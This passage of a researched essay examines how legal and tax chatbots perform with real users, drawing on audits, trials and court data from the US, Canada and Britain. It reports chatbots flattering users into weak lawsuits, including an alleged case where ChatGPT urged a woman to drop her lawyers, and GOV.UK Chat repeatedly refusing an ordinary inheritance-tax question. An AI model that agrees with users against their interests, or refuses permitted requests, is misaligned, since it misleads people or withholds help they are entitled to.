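A transcript also leaves out the user's circumstances. Jessica Frank works on the Litigant Portal, a tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that guides people through court forms. Court experts help to draft its decision trees. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes her trips to courts in three states to watch people without lawyers. She went because a decision tree can set out what the rules require but can't show someone arriving with the wrong form, a nearly flat phone and a hearing in twenty minutes. An answer that takes ten minutes to read may be useless to that person, even if it would be excellent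 for another user.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City opened its MyCity chatbot to business owners in October 2023. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told its reporters that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. All three were illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online, but Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, announced early that year that he planned to shut it down.

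The reporters picked their own questions, so their test can't show how often business owners received bad answers. It does show that serious errors on ordinary questions were easy to find. Owners would have had little reason to doubt the answers, since they came from the city's website. A survey of the chatbot's users would have missed the employees and tenants who stood to lose from this advice.

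### More lawsuits without lawyers

Many people skip the official tools and ask a general chatbot, which no legal panel has approved for their problem. The best evidence on what happens next comes from the US federal courts. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* analyses about 2.8 million civil cases from the fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 11.33% of plaintiffs had no lawyer. Afterwards the figure was 16.94%, and in the last quarter of the period it reached 22.30%.

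The share had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and then began to rise by about three points a year. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before the release and 6,423 after it, while the number of cases with lawyers fell slightly. The share rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases but fell in immigration and social security cases.

Part of the rise comes from changes in which courts and kinds of case were busiest. In the raw figures, the odds of a plaintiff having no lawyer rose by a factor of 1.60. When Cohen-Sasson allowed for the court district and the type of case, the factor was 1.36, which corresponds to a rise from 11.3% to roughly 15%. That is still a large change, and its gradual growth fits the spread of a new technology. But this doesn't prove that chatbots caused the rise, since other things that affect people's decisions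 to sue may have changed in the same years.

To look for AI more directly, Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, filed by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. Each complaint received a score that combined three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so the increase is more useful than the total. After ChatGPT's release, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints in the plaintiff's own format, and by 4.3 points among those on a court's standard form, which leaves less room for AI prose.

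These signs closely tracked estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users from quarter to quarter, which makes it more likely that they reflect AI use. But visible AI writing probably accounts for only a minority of the new lawsuits. The extra cases make up about 35% of the cases self-represented plaintiffs now file, while the share of complaints flagged, with both formats combined, rose by 9.8 percentage points. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so the comparison is rough. Some of the other new plaintiffs may have used AI in ways that leave no trace, such as asking whether they had a claim.

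### Polished complaints and poor results

Cohen-Sasson then compared flagged and unflagged complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, using only those in the plaintiff's own format. The win counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Measure | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiffs not seen earlier in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
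| Closed cases that ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Closed cases that the court dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff wins among cases with a clear judgment | 3 of 47 (6.4%) | 28 of 333 (8.4%) |

The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work but did no better. There were too few wins to support a stronger conclusion, since one more would have put the flagged group slightly ahead. Cohen-Sasson therefore concludes that there is no evidence that flagged complaints had a better or worse chance of winning.

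The difference in dismissals is based on many more cases. One explanation Cohen-Sasson offers is that federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible, and chatbots are better at supplying fluent legal prose and citations than at drawing out the facts of a person's case. Another is that cheap drafting leads people to file weaker claims, including some people who would once have given up. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user may also persuade them that a poor claim is a good one. Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* describes a lawsuit in which the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to dismiss her lawyers and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. This is only one side's account, but it illustrates how a chatbot's tendency to agree could do harm.

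Timing may also explain some of the difference. Many recent cases are still open, and the closed ones include a disproportionate number of quick dismissals. Suppose that courts dismissed half of all cases within six months and took two years to decide the rest. By late 2025, dismissals would make up half of the closed cases from early 2023 but all of the closed cases from early 2025. Because AI use was growing, the flagged complaints are probably more recent on average, so they could show a higher dismissal rate even if judges treated them like the others.

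Plaintiffs also were not randomly assigned to use AI. The flagged group contains more newcomers, who may have done badly with or without AI. The flagging surely also missed some plaintiffs who used AI and included some who didn't.

### Tools with an adviser in between

Some organisations keep a trained person between the chatbot and the client. Citizens Advice, a network of British charities, has tried an assistant called Caddy, which drafts answers to questions from its advisers. A supervisor checks each draft before the adviser relies on it.

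The supervisors' approval rate is a kind of expert panel score from everyday work. Its great advantage over a score on vignettes is that the questions come from clients with real problems. But the adviser has already turned the client's story into a clear question, so a high approval rate is good evidence that the tool helps advisers, but not that clients could use it by themselves.

The approval rate also depends on how carefully supervisors check. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error. A supervisor who catches 18 of them and approves everything else has an approval rate of 82% and lets two flawed drafts through. A supervisor who catches only five has an approval rate of 95% and lets 15 through. A rising approval rate could therefore mean that the tool is improving or that supervisors have stopped reading closely, and someone has to recheck a sample of approved drafts to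 find out which.

Other tools have even less contact with clients. Legal Services Corporation's *A Texas legal services organization built three AI chatbots* describes one that does legal research for a legal aid group's staff and another that finds the group's internal policies and forms. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice* reports that AI cut the time volunteer lawyers spent on paperwork from about an hour to four minutes at clinics in Middle Tennessee that help people clear their criminal records. A lawyer still meets the client and can use the time saved to listen or to help the next person.

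Courts have moved in a similar direction. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026) describes a group that set out to write guidance on AI for people without lawyers, but struggled to find examples that didn't sound like a court endorsing a product, or that stayed low-risk in every setting. The group decided instead to train clerks, librarians and self-help staff to talk to the public about AI. This is safer for the courts, but it doesn't help people who ask a chatbot at home and never speak to these staff.

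### The case for benefit

Many people who use a chatbot for legal help would not otherwise have a lawyer. According to Legal Aid of North Carolina, 92% of low-income Americans' substantial civil legal needs go unmet. Speakers at the webinar that the Cyberjustice Laboratory summarises suggested comparing AI with what people already use, such as Reddit or a well-meaning "Aunt Helen", and thought AI was probably better than either. Nobody seems to have tested this in law, and it could be wrong, because the Oxford trial in medicine found that chatbot users did no better than people using their ordinary sources.

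The federal figures are more favourable to AI than they appear from the dismissal rates. As Cohen-Sasson points out, if more people file and the win rate stays the same, more people win. Even a plaintiff who loses has had a hearing of some kind, which may be worth something to someone nobody would otherwise have listened to. But every weak case costs a defendant money and takes up a court's time, and the plaintiff may lose the filing fee and spend months worrying.

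Poorer people seem to have shared in the increase. Cohen-Sasson notes that the proportion of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to pay, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, and rightly concludes that the surge isn't mainly about the poor. But the total grew so much that the number with a waiver must also have risen by nearly a third, from roughly 1,760 a quarter to 2,310.

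AI advisers may also make legal filings clearer, but there is little evidence that they do. Cohen-Sasson counted citations, and a complaint with many citations can still be hard to follow.

The most convincing successes may come from narrow tasks with fixed rules. Rasa Legal, an American non-profit, has an AI-powered app that helps people find out whether they can clear their criminal records and then clear them. Hsu (2026), in *This lawyer believes in second chances. Now AI is providing a boost*, reports that the app is helping people do this at an unprecedented pace. The outcome is easier to check than in most legal problems, because the record is either cleared or it isn't. A cleared record can help someone get a job or a home.

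### Why court results are a poor yardstick

Good advice can lower the win rate in most disputes. Suppose 100 people have a grievance, 40 with a strong claim and 60 with a weak one. Without advice, they all sue. Half of the strong claims and 5% of the weak ones succeed, which makes 23 wins and a win rate of 23%.

If they all have an excellent adviser, the 60 with weak claims drop them. Of the 40 with strong claims, 30 reach a fair settlement. The ten claims that go to judgment are the hardest to prove, and only two succeed. The win rate drops to 20% and the number of wins falls from 23 to two, but 32 people now get some compensation instead of 23, and 60 avoid the expense of a pointless lawsuit.

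The federal study's win rate covers only cases with a clear judgment for one side, which were 47 of the 406 closed cases in the flagged group and 333 of the 1,911 in the other group. Settlements count as neither wins nor dismissals. If AI helped plaintiffs write a letter that made the other side settle, the win rate would not reflect it. If the letter worked before anyone sued, the dispute would not be in the data.

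Bad advice can also go unrecorded. If a chatbot wrongly tells a worker that the deadline for a claim has passed, or persuades a tenant to accept half of what they are owed, the mistake won't appear in any court file. The worker and the tenant may never learn that they lost anything, so satisfaction surveys may miss it too.

Federal plaintiffs are also an unusual group. State courts handle most cases in which someone has no lawyer, and many of those people are defending against an eviction or a debt claim. For them, success is often a matter of degree. A tenant who is far behind on rent will probably lose the case whatever a chatbot advises, but good advice might win three more weeks to find somewhere to live, or an agreement that keeps the eviction off their record. A researcher who recorded only who won would score that tenant the same as one who never replied to the court.

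Researchers have randomly assigned offers of help from human lawyers, so a similar trial of a chatbot should be possible. It would need to recruit people who have a dispute before any of them has decided to sue, and ask them months later what they did, what they got and what it cost them. Lawyers would also need to judge how strong each claim was at the start, since a $500 settlement could be good or bad depending on the claim.

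## Tax advisers in real use

A tax authority could more easily find out whether its advice worked than a court or a hospital could, because it writes the guidance and later receives the tax return. The Canadian and American authorities both run chatbots for the public, unlike Michaelsen's tax programs of the 1980s, which were built for professional advice. Government auditors in both countries have tested chatbots. They checked the answers but not the results for taxpayers, and their tests show how much an accuracy figure depends on who chooses the questions and who marks the answers.

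### Charlie and the Auditor General

The Canada Revenue Agency launched a chatbot called Charlie in February 2020. Charlie followed rules and gave answers from prepared scripts, according to Escoto (2025). Nardi (2025) reports in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that by late 2025 people had asked Charlie more than 18 million questions and it had cost just over 18 million Canadian dollars, or about a dollar a question.

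Canada's Auditor General tested Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, as a small part of an audit of the agency's call centres (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, 2025). The test had six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two accurately. Other AI tools publicly available online, which the audit doesn't name, answered five accurately.

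The audit reported only that four of Charlie's answers were not accurate, though Nardi's headline called Charlie "wrong most of the time". It didn't specify whether those answers were false or failed to address the question. The difference matters because people will probably keep looking if they get no useful answer, but may stop if they get a false one.

The Auditor General, Karen Hogan, gave a parliamentary committee part of the explanation. She said Charlie struggled with business questions because it contained only general information on personal income tax, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. If it failed both business questions for that reason, it got two of the other four right.

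Business owners did use Charlie, so leaving out the business questions would overstate how well it performed, but they were a small share of its users. The agency told Parliament that Charlie received thousands of business tax questions in 2025, compared with hundreds of thousands on individual taxes before the April filing deadline. It also received more than 430,000 questions about the agency's electronic services between February and April. An audit with a third of its questions on business tax has a very different mix from the questions Charlie received.

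### How little six questions prove

Even if the six questions had been a random sample of what taxpayers ask, two right answers out of six would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 10% to 70%. The other tools' five out of six would be compatible with about 44% to 97%, so the ranges overlap.

The agency said that Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" had at one time been 70%. The chance that a chatbot with 70% accuracy would get two or fewer of six questions right is

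0.3⁶ + 6(0.7)(0.3⁵) + 15(0.7²)(0.3⁴) ≈ 0.07

Bad luck could therefore explain the audit's result, though it isn't the most likely explanation. A chatbot with 90% accuracy would have only about a 0.1% chance of such a result, so even a small test can cast doubt on a claim of high accuracy.

The comparison with the other tools is also weaker than it looks. If they correctly answered the two questions that Charlie got right and three more, they differed from Charlie on only those three. When two equally good tools differ on three questions, one or the other will be right on all three a quarter of the time by chance.

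It is still plausible that the general tools were better, since they could draw on far more material than a set of scripts. Some of that material may have come from the agency, which told The Logic it updates its tax pages so AI tools can find reliable information.

No taxpayers took part in the test. The auditors knew what they were asking and could recognise a wrong answer, whereas a member of the public might have asked a vaguer question and believed the reply.

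### Agents on the telephone

The auditors tested the agency's human agents more thoroughly. Between February and May 2025 they made 167 calls to ask general tax questions. They also listened to recordings of real calls, some about general questions and some about the caller's own account.

| Subject | Auditors' questions: accurate | Auditors' questions: complete | Real general questions: accurate | Real account questions: accurate |
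|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The 17% figure comes from just 50 calls, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025). The agency also objected that general questions make up only about a fifth of its calls and leave more to an agent's judgement.

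The recordings give the agency some support. In all three subjects, agents did better with the public's general questions than with the auditors' expert-designed test questions. The auditors may have asked harder questions, since the "general" calls from the public included simple requests such as how to contact another office. But the auditors listened to only 51 recordings in each subject, and about a fifth of calls are general, so the 50% for individual taxes could be four calls out of eight.

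Hogan told the committee that Charlie's 33% was better than people could expect if they phoned with a general question, as openparliament.ca records. That is true if the question is about individual taxes. Charlie's score, however, covers all three subjects equally, and the agents' average over the same three is higher:

(17 + 56 + 54) / 3 ≈ 42%

Six questions are too few to show whether Charlie or the agents were more accurate. But agents were hard to reach. In the 2024–25 fiscal year, about 10.4 million of 32.2 million calls reached one, after an average wait of 31 minutes. For many people, the alternative to Charlie was no answer that day. Paul Craig, a web developer who built a free chatbot called TaxGPT, told The Logic that taxpayers face "a lot of bad options", including long waits on hold and expensive advisers.

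### The agency's own reviewers

The Canada Revenue Agency already had something like an expert panel for its agents. Its quality evaluators listen to recorded calls and mark them. In 2024–25 they completed more than 130,000 reviews and found the agents 94% accurate, according to the briefing notes in the agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025).

The auditors checked a sample of 51 of these reviews:

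| Subject | Agency's reviewers: accurate and complete | Auditors: accurate | Auditors: complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| Benefits | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Business taxes | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The two groups of experts nearly agreed on accuracy but disagreed widely on completeness. In one case, a reviewer marked a call as accurate after assessing only one answer, although the agent's other answers were wrong. The percentages are consistent with 31 calls on individual taxes and ten on each of the other subjects, so the business figures are based on very few calls.

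A high overall score can also hide a weak area. If 80% of individual-tax calls concern the caller's account and agents are right on 93% of those, and they are right on half of the general questions, their overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.844

This is close to the 84% the auditors found. If accuracy on general questions dropped to 17%, the overall figure would still be about 78%. A manager who watched only the total could easily underestimate the problem, and general questions are the only kind the agency's chatbot is meant to answer.

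### Charlie's successor

The agency piloted a generative chatbot, which composes its own answers, while the scripted Charlie was still in use. In November 2025 it upgraded Charlie to the new system. At the same time, it planned to give the chatbot access to more than 18,000 of the agency's web pages, up from 6,000, so that it could answer more questions on subjects such as business tax.

The agency told Parliament that testing before the release suggested an accuracy of about 90%. It said it couldn't determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing all the transcripts.

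That is true of an exact count, but a good estimate needs only a random sample. If specialists marked 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found about 90% right, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. An agency that reviews more than 100,000 telephone calls a year could manage that. Canada.ca (2025) reports that experts evaluated 30% of the questions in trials of AI Answers, a separate Canadian government assistant. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says that its British pilots, which covered tax among other subjects, also measured accuracy.

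For the next tax season, the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports more than 445,000 chat sessions and 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April, but no accuracy rate. About 66,000 of those questions would have received a wrong answer if accuracy with the public matched the 90% found in testing, and about 131,000 if it fell to 80%. People asked an average of only 1.5 questions per session, so most conversations can't have included much clarification.

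In *CRA's online chat services*, the Canada Revenue Agency asks users to make their questions clearer by writing complete sentences, keeping to one topic and avoiding slang. It recommends asking "When are individual taxes due?" instead of "When are taxes due?"

This advice is sensible, but it asks the public to write more like test designers and assumes they know which details matter. For example, most Canadians must file their tax return by 30 April. Self-employed people have until 15 June to file, but must still pay any tax they owe by 30 April. A self-employed person who asks when to file may get the correct date, 15 June, and then pay six weeks late.

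### Simple answers to complicated rules

People who use the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) online Interactive Tax Assistant answer a series of fixed questions and then get an answer on, for example, whether they can claim a deduction. Legal scholars use the word "simplexity" for this kind of guidance, which presents complex law as though it were simple without changing the law. The guidance suits typical cases but can be wrong for people who fall under an exception.

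Printed leaflets also simplify the law, but their readers know the text was written for everyone. An online tool gives an immediate answer that seems to be about the user's own case and often lacks the qualifications a lawyer would add, which makes the answer more persuasive but not more accurate.

The cost of an MBA, a master's degree in business, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that in 2017 an American employee who sold medical devices was paying for a part-time MBA and wanted to know whether she could deduct the fees. At that time, employees could deduct the cost of education that maintained or improved the skills they needed in their work, unless they needed the education to meet the minimum requirements of their job or it would qualify them for a new trade or business.

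A simple tool might turn these rules into three questions. She answers that the course will improve her skills and that her job didn't require it. The last question is whether the course will qualify her for a new trade or business. She hopes to be promoted to manage the sales team, which feels like a new job, so she answers yes, and the tool tells her she can't deduct the fees.

That may well be wrong, because new duties in the same general line of work don't necessarily amount to a new trade or business. US courts have allowed the deduction for some MBA students and refused it for others. A colleague who is a laboratory technician and plans to become a management consultant could make the opposite mistake. If he thinks of the degree as general education, he may answer no, claim the deduction and lose it when the IRS examines his return.

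All three questions follow the law, but the tool leaves the hardest legal judgement to the user, who takes the words in their everyday sense. Tax specialists testing the tool with a written case about the saleswoman would probably answer the third question as a lawyer would, get the right result, and approve the tool without seeing the error.

The rules have also changed since then. Most employees have been unable to claim this deduction since 2018, although self-employed people still can.

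Simplifying can still be the better choice. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who use a tool have a typical case, and a short answer is right only for them. If 90% of them understand it, about 86 people get correct advice they understand. A full answer that covers every exception is right for all 100, but if only 60% understand it, only 60 people benefit. The short answer helps more people, but it is wrong for the five people with unusual cases. Those who can afford an accountant may discover the mistake, while people on low incomes are more likely to rely on the free tool alone.

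A chatbot could reduce this problem by asking the saleswoman what she does now and what she hopes to do next, then applying the legal test itself. But it could also repeat the simplification more fluently, especially if its answers come from web pages that leave out the exceptions.

### The IRS collections chatbot

The IRS also has a scripted chatbot for people who owe tax or have missed a return. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tested it in March 2025 and described the test in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

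The inspectors first clicked through 206 of the chatbot's prepared paths and found responses that needed improvement in 29 (14%). Some led to a broken link, for example, and one offered a form without instructions for filling it in. The inspectors then typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of these (83%), the chatbot failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced lines of computer code.

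The chatbot thus worked much better when people chose from its menus than when they used their own words. The inspectors chose the terms, so the 83% isn't an estimate of how often it failed the public. The figure is also a poor guide to generative chatbots, which rarely fail to recognise an ordinary phrase. They are more likely to misunderstand a question and still answer it fluently.

Users had little chance of alerting the IRS to these failures. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked whether the information had been helpful and thanked people for feedback that it said would improve the service. IRS officials told TIGTA that they didn't collect or review the responses. Officials had also credited chatbots with reducing telephone calls, but TIGTA found no analysis to support this.

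The records for chats with human staff were not much better. Chats counted as "resolved" if staff had referred the person to another part of the IRS, whether or not anyone solved the problem. Even so, only 46% of chats in 2023 and 2024 counted as resolved. TIGTA warns that the data are unreliable; for example, one report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once.

IRS staff who help the public in person make mistakes too. Inspectors made 91 surprise visits to IRS offices and on four of them got a wrong answer about whether they could claim a credit for a dependent's college tuition, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*. A chatbot that sometimes makes this mistake could still be as good as the help people can already get.

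### Chatbots in tax software

The makers of TurboTax and H&R Block, two leading American tax programs, introduced AI assistants in late 2023. The Washington Post tested both in 2024 and found many of their answers irrelevant, misleading or inaccurate, according to thevergetoday's *Ai tax prep chatbots are giving bad advice*.

In one test, the journalist asked where a daughter who goes to college in another state should file her taxes. TurboTax's assistant replied with irrelevant information about credits and extensions. H&R Block's gave the impression that she had to file in both states. In fact, she would need to file in the other state only if she had earned income there.

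A panel might mark both answers as failures, but H&R Block's could do more harm because it sounds reasonable and could lead the family to prepare, and perhaps pay for, an unnecessary return.

The test is now mainly of historical interest because the models behind such assistants have improved a great deal. The journalist also chose the questions, so the test can't show how often customers got wrong answers. Newer benchmarks such as *TaxCalcBench* are more systematic but don't involve people filing their taxes.

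### Who pays for a wrong answer

In Canada, taxpayers are responsible for their own returns, even if the tax agency gave them wrong advice. The agency warns on its chatbot page that the information may not be fully accurate and that people use it at their own risk. It advises them to consult professionals or other sources before making decisions.

The agency can cancel penalties and interest that resulted from its own incorrect information. It decides case by case, and the tax itself remains due. For example, if the agency's chatbot wrongly tells someone that a $3,000 course will reduce their tax by $750, they might pay for the course and later receive a demand for the $750 plus $100 in penalties and interest. Relief could remove the $100. The person always owed the $750, but they might not have taken the course if they had known its true cost, and nobody compensates them for that decision.

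They may also struggle to prove what the chatbot told them. The agency records telephone calls, but according to its chat page, it doesn't store users' chat history and keeps their questions only temporarily. Anyone who plans to rely on an answer would be wise to save a copy.

In the United States, legal scholars have proposed that people who act on the government's automated guidance should be able to avoid certain penalties. This would move some of the risk to the government, which can correct the guidance. The proposal would be harder to apply when the error began with the user's answers, as in the MBA example. The IRS would have to decide whether the saleswoman's colleague had misunderstood the question or had chosen the answer that gave him a deduction.

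Penalty relief doesn't help people who pay too much or miss a benefit. Canadians must file a return to receive the Canada Groceries and Essentials Benefit, which is worth up to $1,890 in 2026 for a family of four. Suppose a parent with very little income asks a chatbot whether they have to file, and it replies that people who owe no tax generally don't have to. A reviewer who checked only accuracy might approve this answer, but the family could miss the benefit by relying on it.

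### From advice to the tax return

TIGTA warns that inaccurate or insufficient information from a chatbot could lead people to file inaccurate returns. But neither its inspectors nor the Canadian auditors tracked whether chatbot users went on to file inaccurate returns, pay penalties or miss credits, so the accuracy figures don't measure how much money people gained or lost.

Canada's agency could investigate this fairly easily. About 23 million people are registered for its online accounts, and individuals can use the chatbot while signed in. With users' consent and a change to its privacy rules, the agency could compare their questions with the returns they filed. For example, it could check whether parents who asked about filing later claimed the benefit.

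People with complicated taxes have more reason to ask for help, so a fair comparison would need random assignment. The agency could prominently invite a random half of its account holders to use the chatbot, then compare the two halves for late returns, corrections, penalties and benefits claimed. Many people would ignore the invitation, so any difference would be small, but the agency is one of very few organisations that could run such a trial with millions of people.

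Ordinary tax records would still miss many errors, so the agency would also need to examine a random sample from each half in detail, checking for unclaimed credits as well as unpaid tax.

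## Systems scored by both experts and users

Linking chatbot conversations to tax returns would show whether the advice led to good results. Until someone does that, the closest evidence comes from systems that both experts and users have rated. If expert ratings could replace field tests, users should fare better with the systems that experts rate more highly. Results from exam questions and simulated users did not predict people's decisions in the Oxford trial, but no expert panel rated the chatbots' answers there. Two governments and several research groups have since used expert raters, but nearly all of them recorded what users thought of the advice rather than what happened to those users afterwards.

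### Canada's AI Answers

AI Answers is a Canadian government assistant for questions about federal services, including tax, pensions and immigration. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and drew only on government web pages. The government tested it with the public three times. Experts scored a sample of the answers, and users could say whether an answer had helped.

| | Trial 1 (June–July 2025) | Trial 2 (October–November 2025) | Trial 3 (December 2025–January 2026) |
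|---|---|---|---|
| Pages inviting people to try it | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Accurate answers | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive feedback from users | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The experts' score rose with each trial, while users' feedback fell by 23 points. Three trials are too few to establish this apparently strong inverse relationship, because two unrelated measures would run in exactly opposite orders one time in six by chance.

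The rise in accuracy is uncertain. The Government of Canada gives two figures for the number of answers that experts marked in the first trial, 800 and 13% of the total (about 230). With either figure, the one-point rise between the first two trials is within the margin of error. If the true number was 230, the whole rise to 96.7% could also be chance. Software also supplied 174 of the 1,155 marks in the third trial. A stricter grade gives better evidence of improvement. Between the first two trials, the share of "golden" answers, which were fully correct and useful, rose from 66% to 80.5%, while users' feedback fell.

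The experts also marked a filtered set of questions. Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) reports that 12% of the questions in June were one or two words long. In July the team blocked very short questions and offered those users a search instead. It also cut the maximum length from 400 characters to 260, because longer questions were often confusing. These changes may well have helped people ask clearer questions, but they also kept some of the hardest ones out of the accuracy figure, so someone who typed a single word and gave up would not have counted as an error.

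### Why feedback might fall as accuracy rises

The topics changed between trials. The first trial recruited people from the government's sign-in page, while the third recruited many of its participants from pages about employment insurance, public service pensions, Indian status, flu and measles. The Government of Canada describes these topics as more complex. General information may also be less useful for them. For example, someone whose unemployment payment is late wants to know what happened to it, but an assistant that can't see their file can only explain whom to ask. An expert could fairly mark that answer as accurate even if the user reasonably said it didn't help.

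Usually few users leave feedback, and the published results don't give the number who did. A drop from 88% to 65% could be due to chance if only 25 people rated the service in each trial, but that would be very unlikely with 100 in each. Even a large group of raters would be volunteers, who may be more pleased or more annoyed than the typical user.

Other explanations involve the design of the systems. In the third trial, reviewers most often faulted the assistant for linking to a general topic page instead of the exact page the person needed. Some users in the second trial didn't seem to notice the assistant's clarifying questions, which were further down the screen. In both cases, an accurate answer could still leave the user without the form they needed.

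Feedback about calls and visits is closer to an outcome than a thumbs-up. In the first trial, 22% of the people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to phone or visit a government office. In the second, 21% of those who found their answer helpful said the same, which is about 16% of everyone who gave feedback. Nobody checked whether these people phoned later.

Experts and users in the trials must have scored some of the same answers, so the government could check whether people liked the accurate ones more. This would be more useful than checking whether the two average scores moved together, and it would largely remove the effect of changing topics. The Government of Canada (2026) already advises Canadian departments to judge an assistant both by its accuracy and by how many people report that it solved their problem.

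### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat uses guidance on the British government's website to answer questions. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, tested it in two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked a version in the GOV.UK app 2,670 questions over four weeks. The latest accuracy figure was 90%, up from 76% on the earliest benchmark. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. In a survey of app users, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied.

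The accuracy figure and the answer rate have to go together. If the 90% counts only the questions that the chatbot answered, the share of in-scope questions that got an accurate answer is

0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792

or about 79%. The Government Digital Service doesn't specify how it counted unanswered questions, but it can't have counted them all as failures if both figures describe the same questions, because accuracy would then be 88% at most. If it counted every refusal as accurate, the share with an accurate answer would be 78%, so the result hardly changes.

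Counting out-of-scope questions could further lower the share answered accurately. The team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app, half of what people asked there. If the other half were all out of scope, only about 40% of all questions got an accurate answer. But some of the other half may have been greetings, and some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which the chatbot can't do.

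The strict marking may have understated how useful the answers were. Assessors called an answer accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed had dealt with part of the question. Someone who gets half of what they need and a link to the rest may manage well. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team deliberately prefers a partial answer, or none, to a misleading one. This policy protects accuracy but lowers the share of questions answered, and a tester who looked only at accuracy would miss that drop.

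Users' opinions seem to have changed very little as the answers improved. The Government Digital Service (2024) surveyed 157 people who had tried the first version in 2023. Nearly 70% found its responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied, although the answers fell short of the accuracy the site required. The 2026 figures are almost the same, but they apparently come from only 45 survey responses. The true share of app users who found the chatbot useful could therefore be anywhere from about 59% to 84%, a range too wide to rule out either an improvement or a decline.

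One of the pilots' own tests shows that satisfaction can change for reasons unrelated to the advice. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. The researchers asked 144 people for feedback on answers at four different speeds, and satisfaction rose when they simulated faster ones. Speed benefits users, but it does not make an answer more accurate.

The web pilot also included 99 remote sessions in which participants each attempted five timed tasks with the chatbot, which is much closer to a measure of field performance. The Government Digital Service's published findings don't include the share of tasks completed correctly, which would show whether people could use the answers.

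### After the wider release

GOV.UK Chat became available to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026. By mid-May more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, transport and benefits. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the recent pilot but gives no figures for it. The agency's August update, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), is mainly about design and doesn't report accuracy or satisfaction.

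LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from a British group that campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, suggests that the chatbot's accuracy is below 90% on common tax questions. The sample was small and covered only tax, so the result doesn't contradict the official figure. The individual answers are more informative. When asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot said no. But British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a large sum.

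In another test, someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to repay their winter heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident "No". That is right if the pension is their only income, but the £35,000 threshold applies to total income. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and gave the correct link. An expert who read the whole answer might approve it, but a user who stopped after the first line could get an unexpected bill.

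A chatbot gave the consumer organisation Which? a detailed and useful answer about new digital reporting rules. But it repeatedly declined to explain how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, even after the Which? writer rephrased the question. On rental income, it gave the £1,000 allowance and the registration deadline but left out that landlords must choose between that allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

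These examples suggest that users' satisfaction with an answer does not always reflect its accuracy. The person who gave away a house would probably be delighted to hear that no tax was due, even if that was wrong. The person asking about inheritance tax would be annoyed by a refusal, even though it can't mislead them about what they owe.

### Advice for people facing abuse

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) compared expert and user ratings more directly. In technology-facilitated abuse, someone uses phones, trackers or shared accounts to watch or control a partner. The researchers put questions from Reddit, Quora and published research to two general chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two made for people experiencing abuse, Ruth and Aimee.

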